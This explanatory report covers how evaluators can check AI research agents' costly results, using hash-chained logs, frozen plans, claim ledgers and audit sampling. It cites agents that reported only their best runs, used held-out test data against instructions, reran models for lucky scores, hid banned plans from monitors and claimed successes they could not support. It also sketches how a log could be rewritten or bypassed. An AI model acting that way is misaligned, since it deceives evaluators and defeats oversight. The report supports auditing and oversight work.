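# Checking AI-produced research results that are too expensive to reproduce

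## Why some results cannot simply be run again

A research agent is an AI system that plans experiments, runs them and writes up the findings with little human involvement. An evaluator, such as a journal editor or a company considering a change to how it trains its models, must then decide whether to believe those findings. Scientists usually respond to doubts about a result by repeating the work. But some AI-produced findings rest on training runs, large experiments or laboratory work that cost far more than the evaluator can spend on checking.

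An agent's output tends to look like an ordinary scientific paper. The paper is based on code, logs, raw result files and, if the agent trained a model, saved copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The evaluator may receive all of this material or very little. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 24 automated research systems, 83% have public code but only 38% have public random seeds or execution traces, which a reader needs to reproduce a run.

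Plenty of agent-written research is cheap enough to repeat. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites one system that wrote papers for roughly $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. An evaluator with a modest budget could rerun a good deal of that work, if not all 100 papers. Other research is more expensive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering unaided, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. Those authors were unusually well placed to judge because they had already worked on the same questions, which most evaluators have not.

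### Re-execution and replication

Running a result again can mean re-execution or replication. Re-execution means running the same code on the same data to see whether it produces the same numbers. Replication means testing the same claim in newly run experiments, possibly with new code, data or materials.

The difference between re-running code and replicating a result with new code matters because re-running repeats any error in the code. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) gives the example of a metric that is implemented correctly but computed on the wrong split, or portion, of the data. The software passes its tests, but the result is invalid, and running it again gives the same number. A replication with newly written code has a fair chance of exposing the error, though it can also fail for mundane reasons, such as a setting the paper left out.

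Neither re-execution nor full replication is much cheaper than the original research. Re-execution saves whatever the agent spent on dead ends, but otherwise costs what the reported runs cost. A full replication costs about the same, plus the labour of setting it up. The expense also recurs each time someone new wants to check the result. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) makes this point about verification in general, noting that an author structures an argument once, while every later reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. Partial replication is more affordable. The evaluator repeats only some arms of the experiment (the conditions being compared), or repeats all of it at a smaller scale, and learns correspondingly less.

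### Why a computer-checked proof is different

In one area of research, formal proof, checking a result takes far less effort than producing it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The check has so many steps that it needs a computer, and Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

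On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, and released it without a conventional paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, puts the proof at 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than humans have ever written in the language. Nobody could have read that much in a day, but a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

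*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) includes a log of the computing time needed to check the proof. One checking program accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, or about three and a half hours on a single thread. A second, independently written program took 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads. Sutherland also posted the files, so anyone with a large enough machine can repeat the check.

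Trusting the verdict requires trusting very little. Every Lean proof has to pass through a small component called the kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that the community also recommends running proofs through several external checkers, because a bug in one will hopefully be absent from the others. Breitner's own checker, the faster of the two in Sutherland's log, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. None of these programs needs information about how Claude arrived at the argument, how many attempts failed, or whether anyone was candid about the process.

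Mechanical checking can take a lot of computing power. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena, reports that an attempt to compile a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran out of memory and required borrowing a 96-core machine from Anthropic. A person also still has to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem people care about. The same post contains a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code, around 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main result. Confirming the statement was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had already vetted it in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

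A training run leaves nothing comparable behind. If an agent reports that a model trained in a certain way scores 71 on some test, there is no file that a small program could process in half an hour to confirm that this training produced this model and that the method accounts for the score. The obvious check is to train the model again, which costs as much as the first run. Laboratory results are as hard to check or harder, because experiments on physical material also take calendar time. Cory-Wright observes in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that laboratory experiments and clinical trials cannot easily grow as fast as AI systems generate ideas.

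### An invented example

A concrete case helps from here on. It is invented, and its figures are illustrative.

An agent claims that a change to the training procedure makes a language model more truthful. It compared the usual training with the changed training on two datasets and ran each combination with three seeds, for 12 runs in all. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order in which the model sees its data, and results vary somewhat from one seed to the next. Each run took 5,000 GPU-hours, and the whole experiment took 60,000. A GPU-hour is one hour on one of the processors used for training.

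The evaluator has 1,500 GPU-hours, which is 2.5% of the original compute and less than a third of what a single run needs. Even the smallest full-size comparison, with one run in each arm on one dataset with one seed, would need 10,000 GPU-hours.

### Four kinds of claim

The agent's headline is one sentence, but believing it means accepting several claims, and they call for different evidence.

One kind of claim is that an object exists, such as a model that reaches a certain score on a truthfulness test. In experimental work, this is the closest thing to a Lean proof. The agent hands over the weights and the evaluator puts questions to the model, which takes very little compute compared with training it. Ideally the questions come from a held-out test that the agent could not see while developing its method. The claim does not depend on how the model was made, so a company that only wants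 to use this particular model might reasonably check nothing further.

A company that wants to apply the training change to its next model needs to know more, including whether the agent followed the procedure it describes. For example, both arms should have had the same amount of training, and no test questions should have leaked into the training data. The finished models may not show whether these conditions were met, so the evaluator needs a record of what the agent ran and the plan it was supposed to follow.

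Waks and Glocker argue that the plan is indispensable. Suppose a file is missing from a package of results. If the approved plan required that file, the study is not eligible to support its claim, but if the plan made it optional, its absence does not disqualify the study. The package looks the same in both cases, so even a skilled reviewer who sees only the package cannot tell them apart.

Another claim to check is that the agent reported all the relevant runs. In Waks and Glocker's illustration, a plan calls for 24 runs and 20 succeed. Anyone who reads only those 20 results may find them perfectly consistent with one another. To establish that the report is complete, a reviewer needs a list of the intended runs, fixed beforehand, and an account of what happened to each, including the crashes.

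A small test by the same researchers suggests that missing material is hard to spot. They planted one fault in each of eight study packages and showed the packages to 18 AI judges. When the fault left a contradiction inside the package, such as unequal budgets for the two arms, at least 16 judges flagged it. When a required results file was missing, only one did. The other 17 abstained or failed to return a verdict, and none approved the package. The test is more an illustration than a measurement, because it used only eight home-made cases and the judges never saw the full requirements, but it fits the argument about the missing file.

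The last claim is that the method caused the effect. This can be false even if all 12 models exist with the reported scores and the agent followed its plan exactly and left nothing out. The training change may do nothing, and the three seeds may have favored it by chance. Or the changed training may make the model answer "I don't know" more often, which a crude test would score as truthfulness. Evidence for a causal claim comes from the design of the comparison, from enough runs to rule out luck, and sometimes from new experiments that the agent never did. Records help show that a comparison was fair, but they can't make up for one that was never run.

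### Four ways a result goes wrong

Honest mistakes are the most ordinary kind of failure. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) warns that bugs in AI-written research code may silently produce wrong results. In the running example, the scoring script might count blank replies as truthful. The logs would be in order, the paper would match them, and rerunning the code would reproduce every figure. To find the error, someone would have to read the script or write another one.

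This report uses "fabrication" more broadly than everyday usage does, to mean any mismatch between what a paper reports and what its data, code or runs contain, whether or not anyone intended it. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), which re-analyses a benchmark in which only 21 of 135 agent-written papers had passed an integrity audit, uses the word only for numbers that no run produced. It calls a real number attached to the wrong experiment misattribution. That distinction is useful for anyone trying to fix an agent, but for an evaluator, both errors make the paper's table unreliable and both leave evidence in the files. Re-execution is better at catching fabrication than any other failure.

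Selective reporting can exaggerate an effect without falsifying any number. Suppose an agent ran 30 experiments and wrote up the 12 that came out best. Rerunning those 12 with the same seeds would reproduce the results, but fresh seeds would probably shrink the effect. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a study by the research group Epoch AI, in which agents made many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all. The agents' transcripts suggested they were aware of this. Once Epoch AI removed the selection that broke the task's rules, little of the improvement was left. Such selection is hard to detect from the final paper. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* cites an examination of two AI-scientist systems in which selection after the fact was found only through the logs and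 code of the whole workflow.

An AI agent can report real and complete numbers but draw a conclusion that does not follow from them. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) compared agents' verdicts on their own experiments with the logged results. In a contest to train a small language model faster, only 16% of the experiments that agents read as improvements had beaten the best result so far. On hardware-design tasks, the figure was 29%. These misreadings affected later work, because agents built on 91% of the supposed improvements in the training contest.

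Eulig's *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports something similar from particle physics, where agents had to find a measurement that tells particles apart. Four of 15 defended their choice with physics that their own data contradicted. One agent correctly rejected a false assumption that the experimenter had planted, then justified its preferred measurement with three claims that its own tables refute. An evaluator could have caught these errors by reading the tables, without running any computation.

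An agent may also deliberately mislead the evaluator, and this deception can take the form of any of these failures.

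## Securing a record that the agent cannot rewrite

Much of the evidence about how an agent reached its result survives only if someone saves it at the time. If an evaluator asks six months later for the crashed runs, or for the exact data used in a particular run, they may no longer exist. So before the first run, whoever commissions the research has to decide what to log, who will store the log and which plan the agent will follow.

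### What the log should hold

The core of the record is a provenance log, which lists in chronological order what ran, the data and code it used, and the output it produced. Different items in the log support different claims.

| What the log holds | Claim it helps to check | What the evaluator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights and raw answers to every test question | The model exists and reaches the reported score | Score the answers again, or put new questions to the model |
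| Code version, configuration and data fingerprints | The agent followed the procedure it describes | Compare the settings of the two arms and confirm which data each one used |
| Seeds and intermediate checkpoints | The agent followed the procedure it describes | Recompute part of a run |
| Every run started, including crashes | The report covers all the relevant runs | Match the runs against the plan and the paper |
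| Scores for every seed in both arms | The method caused the effect | Compare the gap between arms with the spread between seeds |

A data fingerprint is a short string computed from a dataset. It lets the evaluator confirm later that a file is the one the run used.

*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) adds two easily forgotten items to the record: decisions about which results to keep, and when a human stepped in. If an agent reported only its best experiments, the list of runs shows the others, and the record of selection decisions may explain why they were left out.

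The log also needs to include the version of every AI model used. Mossel (2026) points out in *The Refutability Gap* that most major language models change continually, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment that relied on one. If a hosted model graded the answers in the truthfulness test and has since changed, the evaluator cannot reproduce the grades but can still give the saved answers to another grader.

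*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that keeps an unusually full record. At every step it saves the agents' conversations, the intermediate results and the settings, and it stores each version of the code with a label for the step that produced it. When an audit showed that the system had downloaded held-out test data against instructions, the team used this record to identify the round in which it happened. They then resumed from the state saved at the end of round 5, under tighter restrictions, instead of starting over.

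### Commitments and hash chains

A log is of little use if someone can change it unnoticed. The usual safeguard is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches. Publishing a file's hash early commits the publisher to that version, because if the file changes later, its hash will no longer match. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that this exposes changes without revealing the file.

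A hash chain extends the idea to a growing log. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which each entry's hash covers both the event and the previous entry's hash. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses the fixed word GENESIS instead. Here are three entries from the truthfulness experiment, with made-up hashes cut to four characters (real ones typically have 64).

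| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run 7 starts: changed training, dataset B, seed 1 | GENESIS | 3f9a |
| 2 | Run 7 ends: score 64 | 3f9a | c27e |
| 3 | Run 8 starts: changed training, dataset B, seed 2 | c27e | 81d0 |

Suppose the agent later changes the score in entry 2 from 64 to 71. A checking program recomputes the hashes from the start. Entry 1 still gives 3f9a, but entry 2 gives 5b13 instead of the stored c27e, so the program reports a mismatch. If the agent overwrites the stored hash with 5b13, the check fails at entry 3, which still lists c27e as the hash of the previous entry. If the agent then replaces c27e with 5b13 in entry 3 and updates that entry's hash from 81d0 to 9e44, the chain is consistent again but contains a false score.

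Only someone who kept a copy of the hash 81d0 can detect the rewrite. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, can also detect a complete rewrite only by comparing the record with a copy of the latest hash held elsewhere, for example in storage that locks files against changes. One copied hash protects every entry before it. Entries written since the last copy can still be rewritten undetected, so an evaluator who collects the hash once a week leaves up to a week of work exposed.

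### Who writes the log

The agent should have no write access to the log, and certainly none to the copied hashes. Where the log should be stored depends on whom the evaluator distrusts. Storing it under a separate account on the company's own servers prevents the agent from altering it. But as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* points out, the company could still alter the log, and an outside evaluator would have to trust it not to.

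Events that never reach the log are harder to catch, because hashes protect only the entries that exist. An entry that was false from the start also gets a valid hash. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a test by Dai and colleagues with 28 injected omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log that the agent's control software kept about itself flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

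Zhao also gives a short proof that no method of reading the agent's log alone can establish whether the log is complete. Zhao's example concerns emails, but the argument also applies to training runs. An agent that made 12 runs and logged them all could produce the same log as one that made 15 and left out three bad ones. Any rule that uses only the log must therefore return the same verdict in both cases. "Complete" would be wrong in the second case and "incomplete" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". To do better, the evaluator needs a second record from a writer that the agent does not control.

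For computing work, the obvious second writer is the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to processors and records the hours they use. Twelve runs of 5,000 GPU-hours each should total 60,000. If the scheduler recorded 75,000, the evaluator should ask what used the other 15,000, which is enough for three more runs. The explanation may be innocent, such as debugging. Zhao recommends matching the two records in both directions, which would also expose logged runs that are missing from the scheduler's record.

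### Freezing the plan before the results

Even when the log is complete, an agent can reinterpret its experiment after seeing the numbers. Freezing the plan beforehand makes this harder. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) describes a detailed way to freeze a plan. In that study, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy, and the best methods outscored ideas from experienced human researchers. The agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than a person could check by rerunning them.

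Before training a model, an agent writes a mini-paper without results. It sets out the motivation, related work, training objective, data and settings, and states whether the method uses outside models or test data. The system freezes this text under a fixed identifier and reuses it word for word when the result comes in, so the agent cannot write a new rationale for a lucky result.

Two AI monitors then examine the method. One reads the code for banned shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model. The other compares the code with the mini-paper and rejects the method if the two differ materially or if the mini-paper omits a detail needed to reproduce the run. Approval covers only that exact code, so the agent must apply again after any edit. A separate scoring program evaluates approved methods only, and it returns only aggregate scores. The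 held-out test is stored under a user account whose files the agent cannot read.

None of this stopped agents from rerunning the same model in the hope that chance would produce a higher score. A later review of the agents' full transcripts flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of those cases were reruns of this kind. Comparing the mini-paper with the code would not reveal these reruns, so the evaluator needs a record of every attempt. In eight of the flagged cases, the agent tried to disguise a banned plan from the monitor, which is a reason to keep the transcripts too.

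Chen and colleagues could leave the scoring rules out of the mini-paper because the scoring program applied the same rules to every method. An agent that designs its own evaluation needs a fuller plan. For the truthfulness experiment, the plan would list the 12 runs and specify the test, the comparison, how to treat crashed runs, and what result would count against the method.

### Claim ledgers and evidence gates

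A claim ledger connects the finished paper to the log. For each reported number, it names the file and the run that produced it.

*ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) describes an open-source research system that builds and uses such a ledger. First, a reviewing model, preferably from a different model family than the agent, checks the evaluation code and its output for problems such as scores that match no output file or "correct answers" that a model made up. The system then marks each claim as supported, partially supported or invalidated. A claim whose experiment failed the first audit cannot count as fully supported. Finally, a reviewer with no memory of the earlier conversation checks the resulting paper against the ledger and the raw files, including whether it presents the best seed as though it were typical.

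All this is advisory in ARIS, so a failed audit does not halt the work. There is little evidence that it helps. Yang and colleagues document one overnight run in which the system dropped claims that its experiments did not support, but they have not yet run a controlled test.

Other systems require the agent to provide evidence. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system that checks each experiment before and after it runs. Beforehand, the agent must name the run, the metrics and the files that will prove success. Afterwards, the experiment passes only if experiment-tracking software confirms that the run exists, finished and left the promised files. The ledger entry for one task lists a run identifier, a loss of 1.234, three completed passes through the data and the names of three files.

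Chen tried this on eight small tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Without gates, the agent claimed success on all eight, but the tracking software could not verify any of these claims. With both gates, seven tasks passed, and the first gate blocked the eighth because its contract contained placeholder values.

The comparison is imperfect because the agent without gates did not have to log its work, so some of its eight claims may have been true but undocumented. Chen argues that both gates are necessary because a version with only the second gate still produced two false claims. But according to the paper's case descriptions, the second gate blocked both claims once the runs had finished. The first gate seems to have saved computing time without catching any additional false claims. Chen ran each version only once, and the paper gives both five and six as the number of tasks that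 the one-gate version verified.

In this design, a deceptive agent could still log a made-up file, because the agent's own runs write to the tracking software. The second gate checks that the file exists and, optionally, that a number falls within an agreed range, so if the contract allows any loss between 0 and 5, an invented 1.234 passes. The record therefore still needs outside storage and a second writer. It also helps to compute totals directly from the ledger instead of copying them from the agent's report, as *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) proposes.

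A claim with no record behind it may still be true. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates mismatches from missing evidence in an audit of four research systems on three tasks. For the three systems built by other groups, the audit made 344 checks of whether a claim matched its source, code or experiment. It found 14 mismatches and could not settle 172 checks, half of the total, because the records were insufficient. For the team's own system, which is designed to keep such records, it found 3 mismatches in 362 checks and could not settle 26. The team was hardly a neutral judge of its own system, but the difference in unsettled checks is large and is what one would expect from better records.

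### Finding errors in a large record

A complete record can run to millions of lines of logs and code, so nobody may ever read it. Queen and colleagues tested whether AI auditors could find errors in such records, and whether the way the records were organised made a difference.

In one study, researchers took 50 claims from the final report of each of three research systems that had built classifiers for variable stars. They altered 25 of the 50 to inflate the results, for example by raising a score, changing a sample size or deleting a caveat, and repeated this with five different selections of claims. An auditing model then labelled every claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. It could search the systems' records but not change them. DiscoveryAgent's records were ordered by round and step. Another system, Kosmos, supplied 50 bundles of notebooks and transcripts, and a general-purpose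 coding agent left one unstructured folder.

The strongest auditor reached an F1 score of 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records and 0.268 with the report alone. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both missed alterations and false alarms lower it. Flagging all 50 claims would score 0.667, so without the records the strongest auditor must have missed most of the alterations. Auditors did worse with the other two systems' records, and the drop was larger for weaker auditing models.

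The evidence of an alteration was often present but hard to find. In the Kosmos report, one alteration raised a figure for data coverage from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the relevant summary didn't give the true number and only pointed to another file that did. In the coding agent's report, one alteration deleted a warning that the same data had been used both to choose the model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

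Queen and colleagues built both DiscoveryAgent and the test. They altered only the reports, not the logs, so the test measures how well auditors catch a report that doesn't match an unaltered log. An agent that also falsified its log would be much harder to catch.

A small study with human reviewers had a similar result. Eight people each had an hour to find errors in a paper with 36 planted ones. The four who had an auditing agent and the full records found an average of 3.5 errors each, while the four who had only the paper and the code found 0.25. Reviewers in the first group still missed about nine in ten errors on average. The second group could not use AI tools, so the study does not show how much of the difference came from the records and how much from the AI help.

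### What a perfect log cannot show

A log that is complete, well organised and out of the agent's reach still covers only the computers that feed it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, lists completeness as a non-goal. It protects recorded events but does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. An agent with access to a second cloud account could try 50 seeds there, pick the three with the best results and run only those in the logged environment. The official log would be genuine, and re-execution would reproduce every number. An evaluator can easily prevent this particular trick by choosing the seeds after the agent has frozen its plan.

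An entry linking a run to a set of weights does not prove that the run produced them. To test that, someone has to recompute part of the training or use cryptographic records of the individual training steps.

A log can also accurately record a bad experiment. In a genetics project, DiscoveryAgent needed to group genes that descend from a common ancestor. It grouped them by the first letters of their names, so all genes starting with "CD" were treated as related. The log matched what the code did, but the grouping made no biological sense and undermined that round's conclusion. A later audit caught the mistake only because it covered the method as well as the numbers.

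Checking that a log is intact also won't catch an agent that misinterprets good data. The particle-physics agents that Eulig studied gave explanations that their own tables contradicted, and they would have passed any such check.

### Cost and confidentiality

Logging takes little time compared with training. *Agent Flight Recorder* aims to log each event in less than a millisecond. EviBound's gates and retries raised the total time for eight tasks from 24 minutes to 26, or about 8%. Looking up a file takes no longer after a long run than after a short one, so the percentage increase should be far smaller for a run of 5,000 GPU-hours.

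Checkpoints take more room. For a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, one checkpoint takes up 14 gigabytes. Saving 20 of them in each of 12 runs would take about 3.4 terabytes, and several times more with the extra training state that replay requires. That still fits on a handful of ordinary hard drives, which cost very little compared with 60,000 GPU-hours.

Confidentiality is a more serious objection, since a log may contain trade secrets or personal data. Commitments help because a company can publish a hash today and show the file to one trusted auditor next year. If the file is short, such as a single score, the company should add random characters before hashing it. Otherwise anyone could hash every possible score and see which one matches. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of entries by default and lets the owner disclose them one at a time. The design in *aiAuthZ*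 lets an organisation permanently erase private contents and still verify the chain, because the hashes cover fingerprints of the contents, not the encrypted contents.

Secrets are harder to protect when the auditor is someone else's AI model. Yang and colleagues warn that a full code review in ARIS may send the source code to outside companies. They had planned a local-only option but had not yet built it. A company may reasonably refuse such a review, but the hash of a withheld file shows only that the file existed by a certain date. Any claim that depends on the file remains unverified until someone the evaluator trusts has read it.

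## Choosing which claims to check, and how many

*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) counted about 7,300 claims in 60 papers, or roughly 120 per paper. Even with a perfect record of the research, an evaluator who spent half an hour on each claim would need 60 hours for one paper. Auditors have the same problem with a company's invoices, as do factories with deliveries of parts, and much of what follows borrows from their methods.

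### Breaking a report into claims

FactReview uses language models to check papers claim by claim. It lists every claim a paper states explicitly, and splits a sentence if its parts need different evidence or could receive different verdicts. Suppose the truthfulness paper says that the changed training "improves truthfulness on both datasets at no extra cost". That sentence contains three claims, because the gain could be real on one dataset and absent on the other, and the claim about cost needs different evidence.

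A claim can stand alone and still be too vague to test. For example, "more truthful on dataset B" doesn't specify which runs to average or how big a gap counts. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) presents ARATest, a software library that requires a declaration for each claim in advance. The declaration specifies the quantities to compare, the cases and scope the claim covers, and how to treat rounding and uncertainty. A program that uses no AI judgement then compares the declaration with the evidence and returns "holds", "violated" or "inconclusive".

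For the truthfulness experiment, a declaration might require the mean score over three seeds on dataset B to be at least 2 points higher with the changed training. One poor seed would not refute that claim if the mean stayed high enough. The claim's scope matters just as much. One paper in He and colleagues' collection claims that a new measure predicts the accuracy of image classifiers better than the usual one on four named datasets. In the paper's table, the usual measure predicts better on a fifth dataset, which the claim excludes, so a test that covered the whole table would wrongly reject the claim.

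He and colleagues tried ARATest on 243 claims from 33 research projects, mostly published papers. An AI agent wrote a faithful declaration, tied to evidence, for only 54 of them. Of those, 32 held, eight were violated and 14 were inconclusive. Two of the violations were numerical errors that the papers' authors have since confirmed. One paper reports that its method trains 8.4 times faster than a rival, but its own table gives relative training times of 5,128.3 and 592.1, a ratio of 8.66. Four other violations came from mistakes in the structured files that ARATest reads, not in the papers. Most of the 189 claims without a usable declaration need another kind of check, such as a proof.

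Where a declaration is possible, it makes checking much more reliable. The researchers planted 553 faults in tables from two papers. The program found all of them, while two AI judges given the same evidence found 342 and 319. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A judge got no credit for rejecting a table over a different error, which accounts for 127 of the first judge's 211 misses. The test also assumed the declarations were correct. An agent that writes its own declarations could leave out the hard cases, so the evaluator should at least read them for the claims that matter most.

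### Finding the load-bearing claims

A load-bearing claim is one whose failure would overturn the conclusion. To find these claims, the evaluator can draw a graph linking each claim to the claims it depends on. Some research already comes with such a graph. *CausalSmith* (2026) describes an AI research system that stores each result as a graph of around a hundred statements, and separates what the paper has to prove from what it takes from earlier work. *Universal distance modes from DESI BAO and Type Ia supernovae* (2026), a cosmology paper, has a public file that links every claim to its figures, numbers and code, and to the other claims it depends on.

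Here is part of such a graph for the truthfulness experiment, written as a table.

| Claim | Depends on | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| The changed training makes models more truthful | The next four rows | This is the conclusion |
| Scores rise by at least 2 points on both datasets | The scoring script | The conclusion fails |
| Both arms had the same amount of training | Configuration files | The conclusion fails |
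| The report covers every relevant run | Scheduler record | The conclusion fails |
| The scoring script marks answers correctly | A reading of its code | The conclusion fails |
| The gain is larger on dataset B than on dataset A | The scoring script | The conclusion survives |
| The changed training takes 3% longer | Run times | The conclusion survives |

The paper probably never states that the scoring script works, so a system that extracts only explicit claims would miss that assumption. The evaluator has to add such assumptions by hand, and there are always more to add. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), which proposes claim graphs for research on the inner workings of AI models, acknowledges that no graph is exhaustive. The evaluator can sensibly stop at a claim that they can check directly or already have good reason to believe.

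How much a conclusion asserts also affects which claims it depends on. If the paper concluded only that the method helps on at least one dataset, a fault confined to dataset A would not invalidate that conclusion, but a fault in the scoring script would, because the results on both datasets depend on the script.

The evaluator should check every claim that the main conclusions depend on and sample the rest. If the evaluator checked only one claim in ten, chosen at random, they would miss a false claim of the first kind nine times out of ten. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for auditors of US public companies, makes the same division. Auditors individually examine any item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling, and draw their sample from what remains. FactReview similarly retrains a model only to check a core claim, and only if the computing budget allows.

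Evaluators should expect to find problems. In 52 AI-generated papers from a 2025 conference, FactReview's annotators judged 776 claims flawed or questionable and 615 supported. In 52 papers accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, the figures were 430 and 988. These counts give only rough error rates, because in 40 of the 52 papers in each group the annotators assessed only claims that were central or already in doubt. Most of the claims counted across the whole study, however, came from papers that they annotated in full. They followed the same procedure for both groups, so the difference between them is probably real, at least for the agents of 2025.

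### How many of the rest to check

Suppose that 5% of the claims in a large set are bad. A claim drawn at random is good with probability 0.95, two are both good with probability 0.95², and *n* are all good with probability 0.95ⁿ. In general, if a fraction *f* of the claims is bad, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one bad claim is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

For *f* = 0.05, this first reaches 95% at 59 checks. Financial auditors use almost the same number. The *Financial Audit Manual* from the US Congress's audit office (GAO, 2026) lists 58, which gives 94.9%, and the PCAOB standard uses 60 as an example.

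That calculation assumes that checking detects every error. If a check detects only 70% of errors, each draw exposes one with probability 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035, and the evaluator needs 85 checks. A 70% detection rate is a reasonable assumption, since FactReview flagged 76% of the claims that its annotators considered flawed or questionable.

An isolated error is much harder to find than a widespread one. If one claim among 1,000 is wrong, a random sample of *n* different claims includes it with probability *n*/1,000, so a 95% chance of including it takes 950 checks. A sample of 59 would miss the error 94% of the time.

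| Bad claims | Perfect checks needed for 95% | Needed if a check notices 70% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of a large set | 14 | 20 |
| 5% of a large set | 59 | 85 |
| 1% of a large set | 299 | 427 |
| One in a set of 1,000 | 950 | Impossible with one check per claim |

Even 14 careful checks are likely to catch an agent that invented a fifth of its numbers, but 59 will probably miss a single changed score. Finding no errors in a sample of 59 claims supports the statement that fewer than 5% of all the claims are bad. A set of 1,000 could still contain 49 errors, so sampling cannot replace directly checking the claims that the main conclusions depend on.

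Once a set of claims is large, its size has little effect on how many checks are needed. Ten thousand claims need about as many as a million. A small set needs somewhat fewer. If 10 claims out of 200 are bad, 51 checks are enough. The same arithmetic applies to sampled stretches of a training run.

The evaluator also has to decide beforehand what to do if the sample contains an error. In acceptance sampling, a buyer of factory parts inspects some of them and accepts the delivery if the number of defects stays within a preset limit. GAO's table sets similar limits for auditors. For 90% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, an auditor can check 45 items and tolerate no errors, or check 78 and tolerate one. Good work is less likely to fail with the larger sample. A report with errors in 1% of its claims would fail the 45-item test 36% of the time and the 78-item test 18% of the time.

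GAO tells auditors not to draw a few more items after a failed test and look up the larger sample in the same table. Doing so would give a bad report a second chance to pass. Counting errors isn't enough, because a rounding slip and an invented result each count as one, though the invented result may justify abandoning the sample and examining everything.

### Drawing the sample

An agent that knows which 59 claims the evaluator will check can get those right and neglect the others. It should therefore commit to its claim ledger and the files behind it before anyone draws the sample. Election officials follow this order when they audit ballots, and they choose the sample in public. The Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* describes a meeting at which officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice to produce a 20-digit seed. The Orange County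 Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* explains how a published program then combines such a seed with the list of ballots to select the sample, which anyone can reproduce by running the program.

A claim ledger can take the place of the ballot list used in an election audit. Rolling dice to choose the claims also protects the agent's developer, who might otherwise suspect the evaluator of picking the weakest ones.

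Sometimes the evidence for a selected claim will be missing. If no other evidence can settle the matter, GAO counts the item as an error, so no one gains by losing an inconvenient file. But the rule can also fail sound claims. FactReview wrongly marked 7% of the problem claims as supported and left another 17% unverified. Counting the unverified claims as failures would raise its detection rate from 76% to 93%, but about 22% of the sound claims would then fail too.

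A sample of reported claims also can't reveal a run that the report omits. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors looking for missing items sample from a source that would include them, such as shipping documents to check for unrecorded sales. For a training experiment, that source is the scheduler's record.

The evaluator can sort claims into groups and check a larger share of the groups where errors are more likely or would do more harm. An agent's claims that something improved are an obvious candidate, given how often *Open-Endedness Bench* found them to be wrong. Suppose 190 claims remain after the load-bearing ones, of which 30 are about improvements and 160 are routine. The evaluator checks 20 of the improvement claims and finds two errors, then checks 40 routine claims and finds one. Applying each group's error rate to the whole group suggests three errors among the 30 and four among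 the 160, or 3.7% overall. Dividing the three errors found by the 60 claims checked would give 5%, which is too high because improvement claims are overrepresented in the sample.

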